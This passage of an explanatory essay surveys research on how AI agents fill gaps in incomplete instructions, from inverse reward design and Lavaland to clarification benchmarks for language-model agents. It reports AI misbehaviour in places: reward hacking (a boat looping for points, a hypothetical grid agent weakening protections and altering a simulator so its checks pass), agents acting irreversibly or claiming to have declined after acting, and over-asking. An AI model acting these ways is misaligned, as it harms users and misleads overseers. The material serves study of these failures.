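They also studied which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but doesn't specify what the agent needs. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be useful, but few users could give it, so the question has a low *r* in the clerk's formula.

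Training rewarded CLARITI for asking about information that mattered and that users could supply, and for not repeating itself. It averaged 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The programming agent solved about 37% of the tasks with either set of answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that asking more questions often did not help and sometimes made the results worse, because the extra answers gave the agent irrelevant material to read.

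This is a substantial saving for the user, but every report in this experiment had something missing, so we can't tell from it whether CLARITI would ask no questions when a report was complete. The simulated user could also consult the full report, whereas a real user might have to run the program again to find the error message.

### What if the numbers are wrong?

The clerk's rule needs a probability and two losses, and he doesn't really know any of them. He has no obvious way to convert the price of a ticket into seconds, and a rich traveller would convert it differently from a student. High probabilities are also hard to check. A system that is right 99% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of making 100 guesses without a mistake, so a clean record of that length doesn't show that it has reached 99.8%.

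Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's probabilities often match its accuracy before preference training, but not afterwards. Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident. So an agent may guess too readily even if its developers have set the threshold correctly.

Leaving the numbers out doesn't avoid the problem. Always guessing implies that a question is never worth the interruption, while always asking implies that interruptions don't matter. Horvitz makes a similar point about users who set LookOut's thresholds directly, since their choices still imply something about how much they mind each kind of mistake.

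Rough numbers are often good enough, too. Suppose the clerk knows only that a wrong timetable answer wastes between 30 and 120 seconds. The threshold for guessing is then between 67% and 92%, so he should guess if he is 95% sure and ask if he is 50% sure, without a more precise estimate. Between those thresholds he may make the wrong choice, but it usually wastes little time. If he is 78% sure and a wrong answer wastes 60 seconds, guessing instead of asking loses about 3 seconds on average.

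A fixed threshold is harder to defend when the same agent does many kinds of work. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call such thresholds brittle because developers have to tune them for each task. In their method, the agent compares the expected benefit of a question with the effort it demands from the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method consistently matched or beat their best hand-tuned thresholds.

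A system can also improve its probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) concludes that agents make better decisions about when to gather more information if they start from calibrated probabilities, ones that match how often things turn out to be true. LookOut kept learning from its users by recording whether they opened their calendars soon after reading a message, which gave it some evidence of when it had wrongly done nothing. The station clerk gets no such evidence from a traveller who never hears about the express.

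Small errors in a probability matter most when a mistake has serious consequences. Suppose an agent reports that it is 99.9% sure which ticket to buy, but agents that report this are right only 98% of the time. Under the rule, it buys the ticket without asking, which loses the traveller 100 seconds on average, while a question would have taken 10. This is one reason to make an agent check with the user before certain purchases, whatever confidence it reports.

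## What an objective does not mention: the lava example

A clerk who is deciding whether to ask about the 14:10 knows what he is unsure of, but someone who programs a robot may leave out something she never thought of. She often gives the robot its instructions as a *reward function*, a formula that awards points for some outcomes and deducts them for others, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the robot's score.

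### Grass, dirt and lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) imagines an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that travels to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she awards points for reaching the target quickly and deducts some for driving on grass. The robot does what she wants on this terrain, but later it encounters lava. Her formula has no penalty for lava, so if the shortest route crosses it, the robot drives in and is destroyed.

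Alice hadn't considered lava, just as the traveller had never heard of the express, so her silence about it was no evidence of what she wanted. The robot behaved as if she had considered lava and decided that it didn't matter.

A robot with a camera could do even worse. If Alice trained its software to recognise only grass, dirt and targets, it has to label lava as one of the three. It might label the lava as a target, and the robot would then head for it.

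### Working back from the formula

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in the light of the terrain she had in mind. They call the problem *inverse reward design*. The robot could solve it like this:

1. It lists the objectives that Alice might really have, including some in which lava is harmful, and gives each a prior probability.
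2. It works out how it would behave on her training map if it followed the formula she wrote.
3. It scores that behaviour by each possible true objective, and does the same for other formulas she could have written.
4. It raises the probability of the true objectives that would have made her likely to write this formula, and lowers the others.

An objective consists of weights, the points for each feature of the terrain. In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to", the rule is:

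P(true weights | stated weights, training map) ∝ P(true weights) × P(stated weights | true weights, training map)

The last term is the chance that Alice would have written this formula. It is proportional to exp(β × *S*), where *S* is the score, under the true weights, of the behaviour her formula produces on the training map. To get a probability, we divide by the sum of exp(β × *S*) over every formula she might have written. The number β measures how good a designer she is, and works like the rationality setting for the traveller who says "the train".

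Here is an example with invented numbers. Reaching the target earns 10 points and crossing a square of dirt loses 1. The robot considers it possible that lava is harmless and a square of it loses 1 point, like dirt, or that lava is harmful and a square loses 10. It starts out 80% sure that lava is harmless. Alice could have written a formula that omits lava, in which case the robot would treat lava like dirt, or one that subtracts 10 points for each square of lava. We set β to 1.

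Alice's training map has no lava, and the best route crosses four squares of dirt. Both formulas send the robot along that route, which scores 10 − 4 = 6 whether or not lava is harmful. So Alice was equally likely to write either formula, whatever she thinks of lava. The robot learns nothing from the omission and remains 80% sure.

Now suppose her training map did have lava. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six squares of dirt. The table shows the robot's true score under each formula.

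| | She omits lava, so it goes direct | She penalises lava, so it takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | 6 | 4 |
| Lava is harmful | −3 | 4 |

If lava is harmless, she would omit it with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or 88%. If it is harmful, she would omit it with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁴), or about 0.09%, because she would have watched her robot drive into it. The robot should now be more than 99.9% sure that lava is harmless. Her formula is the same in both cases, but she had a reason to mention lava only in the second.

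### Why the robot goes round

Being unsure about lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose Alice trained it without lava and it now meets the map with the detour. It is still 80% sure that lava is harmless. The direct route has an average score of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−3) = 4.2 and the detour scores 4, so a robot that picks the route with the higher average score drives through the lava.

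Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples objectives that Alice might have and picks the route whose lowest score is highest. The direct route could score −3 and the detour can't score less than 4, so the robot takes the detour.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares this method, using 100 sampled objectives, with one that deducts points for variance, a measure of how much the possible scores differ. Someone has to choose the size of the deduction, which determines how cautious the robot is. In our example, the direct route has a variance of about 13. Deducting a tenth of that lowers the route's score from 4.2 to 2.9, and the robot takes the detour. Deducting a hundredth lowers it only to 4.07, and the robot crosses the lava.

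Someone also has to decide what a cautious robot falls back on. Points are relative, so the worst case depends on what the robot compares routes with. A robot that compares them with staying put will tend to stay put whenever it is very unsure, while one that compares them with its usual behaviour on the training map will try to do something similar on the new map. The second comparison worked best in the experiments, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the two maps were so alike.

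### What happened in Lavaland

The researchers tested this on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers supplied the formulas themselves, so the tests did not involve a real designer who had forgotten something. They counted how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. It entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the formula literally. In another version, the readings from two sensors had always matched during training, but lava now registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

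A harder version had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers fitted a formula to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, with scores of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot still mostly kept out of the lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot could treat it cautiously.

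Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. It also can't find Alice's true objective unless something close to it is on the list of candidates. They expected the robot would need to ask her follow-up questions.

### The vase that nobody broke

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) start from a different default, which is that people probably want the things they have left intact to stay that way. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though she has been walking around the room, which suggests that she doesn't want it broken.

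Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on 30% of her trips across the room. The vase would survive ten trips only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), whereas someone who did care would almost always leave it intact. A robot that began at 50% and finds the vase intact after Alice's ten trips should be about 97% sure that she cares about it. The robot learns little about the carpet, because the carpet would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

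Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, uses the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived to infer the objective that best explains how she left the room. It then adds this objective to the one she stated. The algorithm needs a model of how the world works, which includes, for instance, the fact that vases don't mend themselves. The researchers also had to write the list of relevant features by hand.

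They compared it with three other robots. One followed only the stated objective, one also lost points for any change to the listed features, and one lost points for closing off options, as when breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

| Desired behaviour | Stated objective only | Penalty for change | Penalty for closing off options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
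| Spare the vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, unasked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replace the train's battery, unasked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The toy train's position was one of the features the robot was penalized for changing, so the robot broke the train to stop it moving.

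Alice would never have come near the distant vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. Shah and colleagues' robot therefore learned nothing about her preferences from finding it intact, and broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she might have hit the vase, and didn't break it.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she has had only a few moments to pick them, but if she has had a hundred, she can't want them much.

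### Three readings of the same silence

Each way of treating an unmentioned thing suits some cases and fails in others.

| What the robot assumes | What it does | Where this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't matter | Ignores it | The robot drives into the lava |
| Its value is unknown | Avoids it | The robot passes up the pot of gold |
| People want it kept as it is | Leaves it alone | The toy train's battery runs out |

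The first assumption, that unmentioned things don't matter, is right surprisingly often. An objective for a delivery robot leaves out the colour of the front doors, the names of the streets and countless other things that don't matter, and a robot that was wary of them all would be unable to make deliveries.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm replaces the battery because it also considers why things are as they are. One battery is gone and the train is running, so Alice probably put the battery in. But this works only for things that people's actions have shaped. The researchers give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which we need but didn't put there, so the robot wouldn't infer that we want to keep it. They also warn that the robot may draw bad conclusions if it sees only part of a long plan. If it arrives when Alice has painted half a wall, it might conclude that she likes the wall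 half painted.

She may also put up with something because she hasn't learned how to change it. For example, a new tenant's flat may be cold because she hasn't learned to work the heating. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what people want while they are still learning to get it. They prove that some methods work under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

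All three assumptions can fail on a single journey. Suppose a program books a traveller the cheapest ticket to Montreal that arrives by seven, and it has only ever had trains to choose from. One day the cheapest option is a replacement bus. If the program assumes that the change to a bus doesn't matter, it books the bus, and she may be carsick for five hours. If it avoids anything unfamiliar, she may pay an extra $40 to avoid a bus she would have enjoyed. Her past tickets are all for trains, but that doesn't show she would refuse a bus, because she never had the chance to choose one. The program could find out by asking her, but only if it identifies the bus as something to ask about.

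### What has become of the idea

The original experiments were small, using simple grid worlds and simulated people, and they predate modern language models. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) moved the vase idea from grids to a physics simulator. The program learned to simulate human actions backwards in time, and could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single moment of someone performing it.

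The closest test with real people's preferences is a study of tidying. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people put away household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges and other storage places, then tested whether programs could predict where each person would put the rest. Programs did better when they used both the person's earlier arrangements and what was already on the shelves. People were less consistent than the rules researchers had written for imaginary users. One person kept moving the peanut butter, so its current shelf was only one of several acceptable places. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a tidying system that can also decide not to put an object away.

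The lava example changes with language models because they have prior knowledge of lava. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on text versions of grid worlds much like Lavaland. The instructions covered only the map, the model's own symbol and the available moves, but the models still inferred that squares marked L were lava.

The models didn't always stay out of the lava. In the lava world, where the maximum score was around 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and the best model −7. In one run GPT-5-mini went safely round the lava. In another it correctly identified lava as dangerous, but wrongly placed itself level with the gap and moved up into a lava square.

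In other worlds, the designers cared about something that the visible score left out. One was a race in which a boat could earn points by moving back and forth over the same square instead of completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, it scored 22. A version of the model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told. They conclude that missing instructions weren't the main problem, since a capable model could infer the task. But the added instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two versions, so the omission mattered a great deal for the weaker one.

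Training smaller models to raise the visible score didn't improve the hidden score, which sometimes fell. Developers face similar gaps when they train language models. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes, rewards for mathematics typically don't check the intermediate steps, and rewards for programming depend on tests that can't cover everything.

Alice could add a penalty for lava after losing a robot. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can usually fix any one mistake this way, but argue that a very capable agent has too many other ways to go wrong. They imagine an agent that runs the software for a power grid and loses points for blackouts and failed safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective systems switch the power off, so the agent makes those systems less sensitive. It then alters the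 simulator so its code still passes.

They calculate the minimum information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. This minimum grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs in case it can't achieve that one. If identifying a safe outcome takes 1,000 bits and the agent can achieve only one such outcome in a million, the designer must supply roughly a billion bits. For a real programming agent, they suggest the figure could be millions or billions of terabytes.

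These numbers depend on an assumption that seems too strong. The main theorem assumes that when the agent learns how good one outcome is, it learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that the total would still be enormous if equally good outcomes were grouped together, but they assume that the agent can't generalise from one group to another. People generalise like this all the time. For example, someone who knows that lava destroys robots can reasonably guess that a furnace would too.

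Their proof also applies only to a fixed objective. One remedy they suggest is for the agent to keep learning what people want while it works, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped the robot would ask Alice questions. Agents may need specific training for this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on small agents that learned from examples of actions they should not take. None of them learned to ask which contact the user meant when a task left it unclear.

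A user who types a request to an agent is in much the same position as Alice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's prompt as the stated objective and what the user has in mind as the true one. The difference includes requirements the user never stated and options the user had already rejected without writing down why, so an agent can follow the prompt exactly and still do something the user had ruled out.

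## Language-model agents given incomplete instructions

It is hard to tell whether an agent has filled a gap in a request correctly, because usually only the user knows what belongs there. Researchers therefore tend to remove some details from a complete request, give the agent what remains, and judge its work against the complete version.

Testing agents by deleting details from complete requests can make defaults look worse than they are. A traveller who asks "When does the train to Montreal leave on Sunday?" includes "on Sunday" because she knows the clerk would otherwise assume she meant today. If we delete those words and the clerk gives today's departure time, we have to mark him wrong, although he has read the shortened question the way most people would mean it. Many real travellers who don't mention a day are leaving today, but such a test may include few of them.

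### Well-supported answers to another question

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, reduced this problem by first finding out what people leave out. They studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Over two weeks, three junior researchers asked one of these agents, DR Tulu, questions from their own work. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the query and tried again until they were satisfied.

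This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of them, the final query contained something that the first had lacked.

| What the first query lacked | Examples | Share of the 176 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A period, a place, a group of people | 45% |
| Terminology | The technical name for something | 37% |
| Preferences | What to compare, how to present the answer | 33% |

About a fifth of the first queries lacked more than one of these. A junior researcher can't use a technical term they don't know, just as the traveller couldn't ask for an express she had never heard of.

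Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from 886 queries in three existing tests, replacing technical terms with everyday words. They checked the results by hand and called the new test UNDERSPEC-DR. Three agents wrote reports: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored how well each report met the need expressed in the complete query. These are the average scores on one of the three tests, ResearchQA:

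| What the query lacked | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.1% | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Preferences | 69.4% | 49.6% | 76.3% |
| Scope | 61.5% | 46.6% | 68.1% |
| Terminology | 56.5% | 44.9% | 62.4% |
| All three, where present | 29.4% | 21.5% | 33.4% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because not every query had every kind of detail to remove. For example, only 27 of the ResearchQA queries included preferences. But the agents clearly did much worse when all the details were missing. On the other two tests, they lost between 26% and 53% of their original scores.

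Leaving details out of the query made no clear difference to how reliable the citations were, though they weren't very reliable to begin with. With complete queries, about 50% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims it cited them for, compared with 51% with the most incomplete queries. For GPT-5.4, the figure went from 71% to 69%, which wasn't a significant change.

One of the queries asks about giving tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a mist to patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. A doctor asking about tonsils could find that every citation supported the text and still not have the answer she needed.

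Checking the sources can't reveal this kind of mistake. The clerk who says "ten past two" is giving the time correctly from an accurate timetable. If the traveller wanted the express, the clerk's mistake was looking up the wrong train. The doctor would probably notice that her report was about lungs, but a reader who asked about one country and got figures for the whole world might not.

### Asking, stating an assumption or carrying on

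Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses into three groups, which match the three ways a clerk could respond. An agent could ask the user a question, state an assumption and write the report anyway, or show no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table covers the ResearchQA queries with every kind of detail removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
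|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

GPT-5.4 responded with a question much more often than the other two did. This may have lowered its score, because the test had no user to reply and a question doesn't meet the criteria for a report.

Agents stated assumptions more often in another of the tests, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so for 51% of the most incomplete queries. But in three of the four kinds of incomplete query, agents that stated an assumption lost more of their score than agents that didn't seem to notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents notice the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill.

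The scores also don't count the user's chance to correct a stated assumption. That chance would have done little for even a real user, because the agents worked alone until the report was finished. If a deep research agent instead wrote "I'll assume you mean bleeding in the lungs" before its first search, the user could correct it in a few words instead of reading a long report and starting again.

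### Do programming agents notice?

The effect of a missing detail is easier to measure in programming tasks, because a correct repair must pass tests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real software bug reports that people had already checked for completeness. GPT-4o summarised each report so that an agent would understand the general problem but lack enough information to solve it. The summaries left out more than real users usually do, since even incomplete reports from real users tend to include more error messages and bits of code.

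The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. The agents almost never asked questions unless the instructions encouraged them to. The researchers then gave each agent either a full or a shortened report and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The table shows the change from neutral wording to wording that said success depended on having all the details.

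| Model | Shortened reports it didn't ask about | Full reports it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% → 66% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

With the stronger wording, Llama asked about almost everything, whether or not anything was missing. DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked at all. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at both asking when it needed to and proceeding when it didn't.

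### How much a question recovers

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions of a user played by GPT-4o, which had the full report and details of which files needed changing. If an agent asked about anything else, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have the information.

Asking the simulated user questions raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek 59%, and Llama 54%. No model fully made up for the missing details, although the simulated user was always willing to reply.

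Some of the difference came from the models' questions. Llama's tended to be general, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and the replies provided little information. DeepSeek's were often about details of the program that a user wouldn't know. The two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then used questions to get information they couldn't find there.

Qwen asked six questions per task on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but by one automatic measure they got about the same amount of information. When the user told Qwen which file to change, it often searched the code for the file anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks in which it was told the file and 55% of the others.

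The questions didn't save the agents any work either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't. The extra steps are probably worth it to a user if the program ends up working, but the user also has to spend time replying.

### Filling in a form that has no blanks

When an agent calls a tool, it often can't leave a detail vague the way it can in a report. A weather service, for instance, may require the name of a city. The city is a slot, much like the destination in the old travel programs. In those programs a designer had decided whether to supply a default or ask, but a language model can put any city in the slot, and nobody has decided which one it should be.

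For *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online tools and examined the ones that would cause trouble. Of these, 56% left out something the tool needed, as in "Set an alarm to wake me up", 11% could refer to more than one thing, 17% contained a mistake, and 15% asked for something the tool couldn't do.

The researchers then built a test called Noisy-ToolBench by introducing these problems by hand into 200 clear requests. A simulated user had the answer to the question the agent should ask. The next table shows results for requests with missing information. In the second and third columns, the agents had ordinary instructions to reason step by step. In the last two, they were also told to check before each call whether the request was complete, and to ask if it wasn't.

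| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls | Asked, when told to check | Right calls, when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 48% | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 48% | 90% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 26% | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 22% | 80% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 16% | 78% | 54% |

These models are now outdated too. The two trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the least likely to ask a clarifying question, though they could often find the right one when the instructions told them to check.

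o3-mini made the right calls in 16% of cases without ever asking the right question, so some of its guesses must have been correct. But a tool usually can't tell a good guess from a bad one. If an agent sets the alarm for seven when the user wanted six, the tool accepts the time and reports success. She finds out when she wakes up.

The last two columns also show that asking the right question doesn't ensure the right call. For GPT-4o, the check raised the share of cases in which the agent asked the right question from 52% to 90%, but the share with a correct final answer rose only from 34% to 36%. Most of the remaining failures must have come after the question, for instance when the agent used the tool or read its output.

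### Knowing when not to act

If a test contains only defective requests, an agent can do well by always asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by testing agents on pairs of tasks. In one task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

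The test has 263 pairs in 42 simulated settings. Liu and colleagues ran it on 17 models, including several released in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Both models' developers have since released newer ones. On average, the 17 models passed about 51% of the pairs in which the change removed a detail and 39% of those in which it made the requested action ambiguous. Each of these two groups had fewer than 40 pairs, and each agent tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

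On average, the models succeeded in 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those they should have refused or asked about. Newer models from Anthropic and Google had improved at refusing or asking when they should, but OpenAI's GPT-5 series and DeepSeek's models had become worse at this while getting better at carrying out tasks.

According to the clerk's rule, an agent should need more confidence before changing something than before looking something up. But the models stopped when they should have in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an e-mail, and in 61.8% of those that only required a report. This suggests that they weren't adjusting their threshold to the stakes. The comparison is an imperfect test of the rule, since some changes are harmless and a wrong report can be serious.

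Some tasks looked fine at first, and the reason to stop appeared only when the agent used a tool. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent. In terms of default logic, the agent had information about an exception but still acted on the default.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to cancel her outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. As with "the next train", it matters whether there is a free seat. The researchers saw agents cancel the flight first and then find they couldn't book a suitable replacement, which left the user with no flight. The agents had assumed a seat would be available, which they could have checked without asking her anything.

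An agent that fails to stop properly can also mislead the user about what it has done. In about 18% of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent did no harm but didn't explain why it hadn't finished. In about 20%, it went ahead without a warning. In 2.6%, it took the action or produced the result and then told the user it had declined.

### What developers leave out of their prompts

Developers, like users, leave things out. A developer who builds a travel adviser on a language model writes a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The developer may ask for a friendly tone and forbid bookings but forget to tell the model to mention visas. If the model doesn't mention them by default, every traveller who needs one may be affected.

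Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, and a language model suggested others. The researchers kept only requirements that at least one of three people considered important. They then wrote prompts that each stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements.

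The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if it met the requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did this in 41.1% of cases. In the other 58.9%, a model may still have met the requirement often, since even a 90% rate fell short of the standard. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.

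The models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as giving a summary at the beginning, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning about the weather. The reminder about visas belongs to the second group, because it matters only when someone is going abroad. These are the requirements a traveller most needs a clerk to think of without being told.

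The models' guesses about unstated requirements were also less stable than their handling of stated ones. A model's defaults can change unannounced when developers update it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that a reader could skim, so a company that hadn't asked for this could have got different output from the same prompt.

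Stating more requirements in a prompt can make a model follow each one less reliably. When Yang and colleagues gave models one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When they gave 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few of the requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also failed to meet some that didn't. So a developer may do better to leave out requirements the model meets without being told, provided she keeps checking that it still meets them. A search program that chose which requirements to state improved Llama's results by 3.8% while shortening the prompts by more than 40%.

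Developers don't seem to make this choice well themselves. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being given them, so the people who wrote those prompts had often included instructions the models didn't need.

### Where a model's defaults come from

Unlike the ATIS committee's rules for flight queries, most of these defaults were never written down. A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in huge amounts of text. If a user asks for the weather without naming a city and the model has to call a weather tool, it fills in the city with something that often appears in that position. Wang and colleagues attribute the details that agents invent to this training. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by training a model in another way.

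Yang and colleagues think that many formatting defaults come from later training on example replies and people's preferences. A summary at the beginning suits most tasks, so developers may have rewarded it often enough for the model to write one without being told. This origin would also explain why an update can change a default, since each new version goes through its own training.

Wen and colleagues found some evidence of learned defaults in their agents' searches. They tried to trace each word of a search to the user's query, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found. When they removed details from a query, fewer of the search words came from the user, and in most cases more had no visible source. The agents probably drew these words from what they had learned in training. But a word without a visible source could also be a harmless synonym, so the measure doesn't show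 how many guesses were wrong.

The agents also changed direction more often when details were missing. They found more new documents but made no greater use of them in later searches. They couldn't learn what the user had meant by searching more widely, because that information wasn't on the web.

A default learned in this way depends on what is common in the training text, which may differ from what is common among the system's users. Suppose that 70% of the dates in a model's training text put the month first. If the model always chooses the likelier reading, it will take "3/4" to mean 4 March. In a country where everyone puts the day first, it will be wrong every time unless it uses other evidence, such as the user's location or a date like 25/12 elsewhere in the message.

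The Dutch developers who adapted a German timetable program could find its rule for "morning" and change it. A company that uses a language model has no such rule to look up, but it can put the local convention in the prompt if it realises one is needed. None of the experiments described here compared users in different countries, so it is unclear how often a model assumes the wrong convention.

An individual can also differ from the people around her. Most people who ask about tranexamic acid mist may well want to know about the lungs, but the doctor who treats patients after tonsil operations doesn't. An agent that had seen her earlier questions might have known this.

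### Guesses that turned out right

Sometimes the model's default is what the user needed. One of the shortened reports in *Ambig-SWE* concerned a program that reads two-digit years, where "70" might mean 1970 or 2070. Qwen 3 Coder recalled several conventions used in other software and concluded that the program's rule didn't follow the accepted one. It then wrote a correct fix, so the user would have gained nothing from being asked a question.

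Years suit this kind of guess because programmers have written standards for them, but there is more than one convention. One that Qwen recalled reads 69 as 1969 and 68 as 2068, while other systems use a range that moves with the current year. A model that had learned the wrong convention for the program would have applied it just as readily. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also point out that some models may have been trained on the original fault reports or their solutions, which would make their guesses more accurate than they would be on new problems.

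Wen and colleagues give two examples in which a missing detail did no harm. When they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a query about treating eczema with the drug methotrexate, DR Tulu still discussed moderate and severe cases, and its score stayed at 100%. In a query about cleaning biogas, they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". The agent covered the original materials along with some others, and its score rose from 59% to 84%. It covered several possibilities, as Clark's merchants did when they named every card they took.

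### When another question doesn't help

Agents can also ask too much. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested what models do after a user replies to their clarifying question. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and had a language model reply to each question as six kinds of user. The model being tested should have answered the request if the user gave a clear answer or refused to clarify, and asked again if the reply was vague, contradictory, off the subject or wrong.

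| Model | Asked again after a clear answer | Asked again after a refusal | Answered the request after a vague reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 64% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3% | 27% | 64% |

The first two models handled vague replies well, partly because they kept asking questions no matter what the user said. Qwen was much better at accepting a clear answer but also accepted vague ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the more general fault across the ten models tested was answering too soon, especially later in a conversation. The same model can ask too many questions in some cases and answer too soon in others. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

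The figures for clear answers may exaggerate how often a second question was unnecessary, because the researchers treated a request as complete once the user had answered one question clearly. That makes sense for a weather forecast request missing only the day. But another of their examples is "Help me write a report." After learning the subject, a model might sensibly ask how long the report should be.

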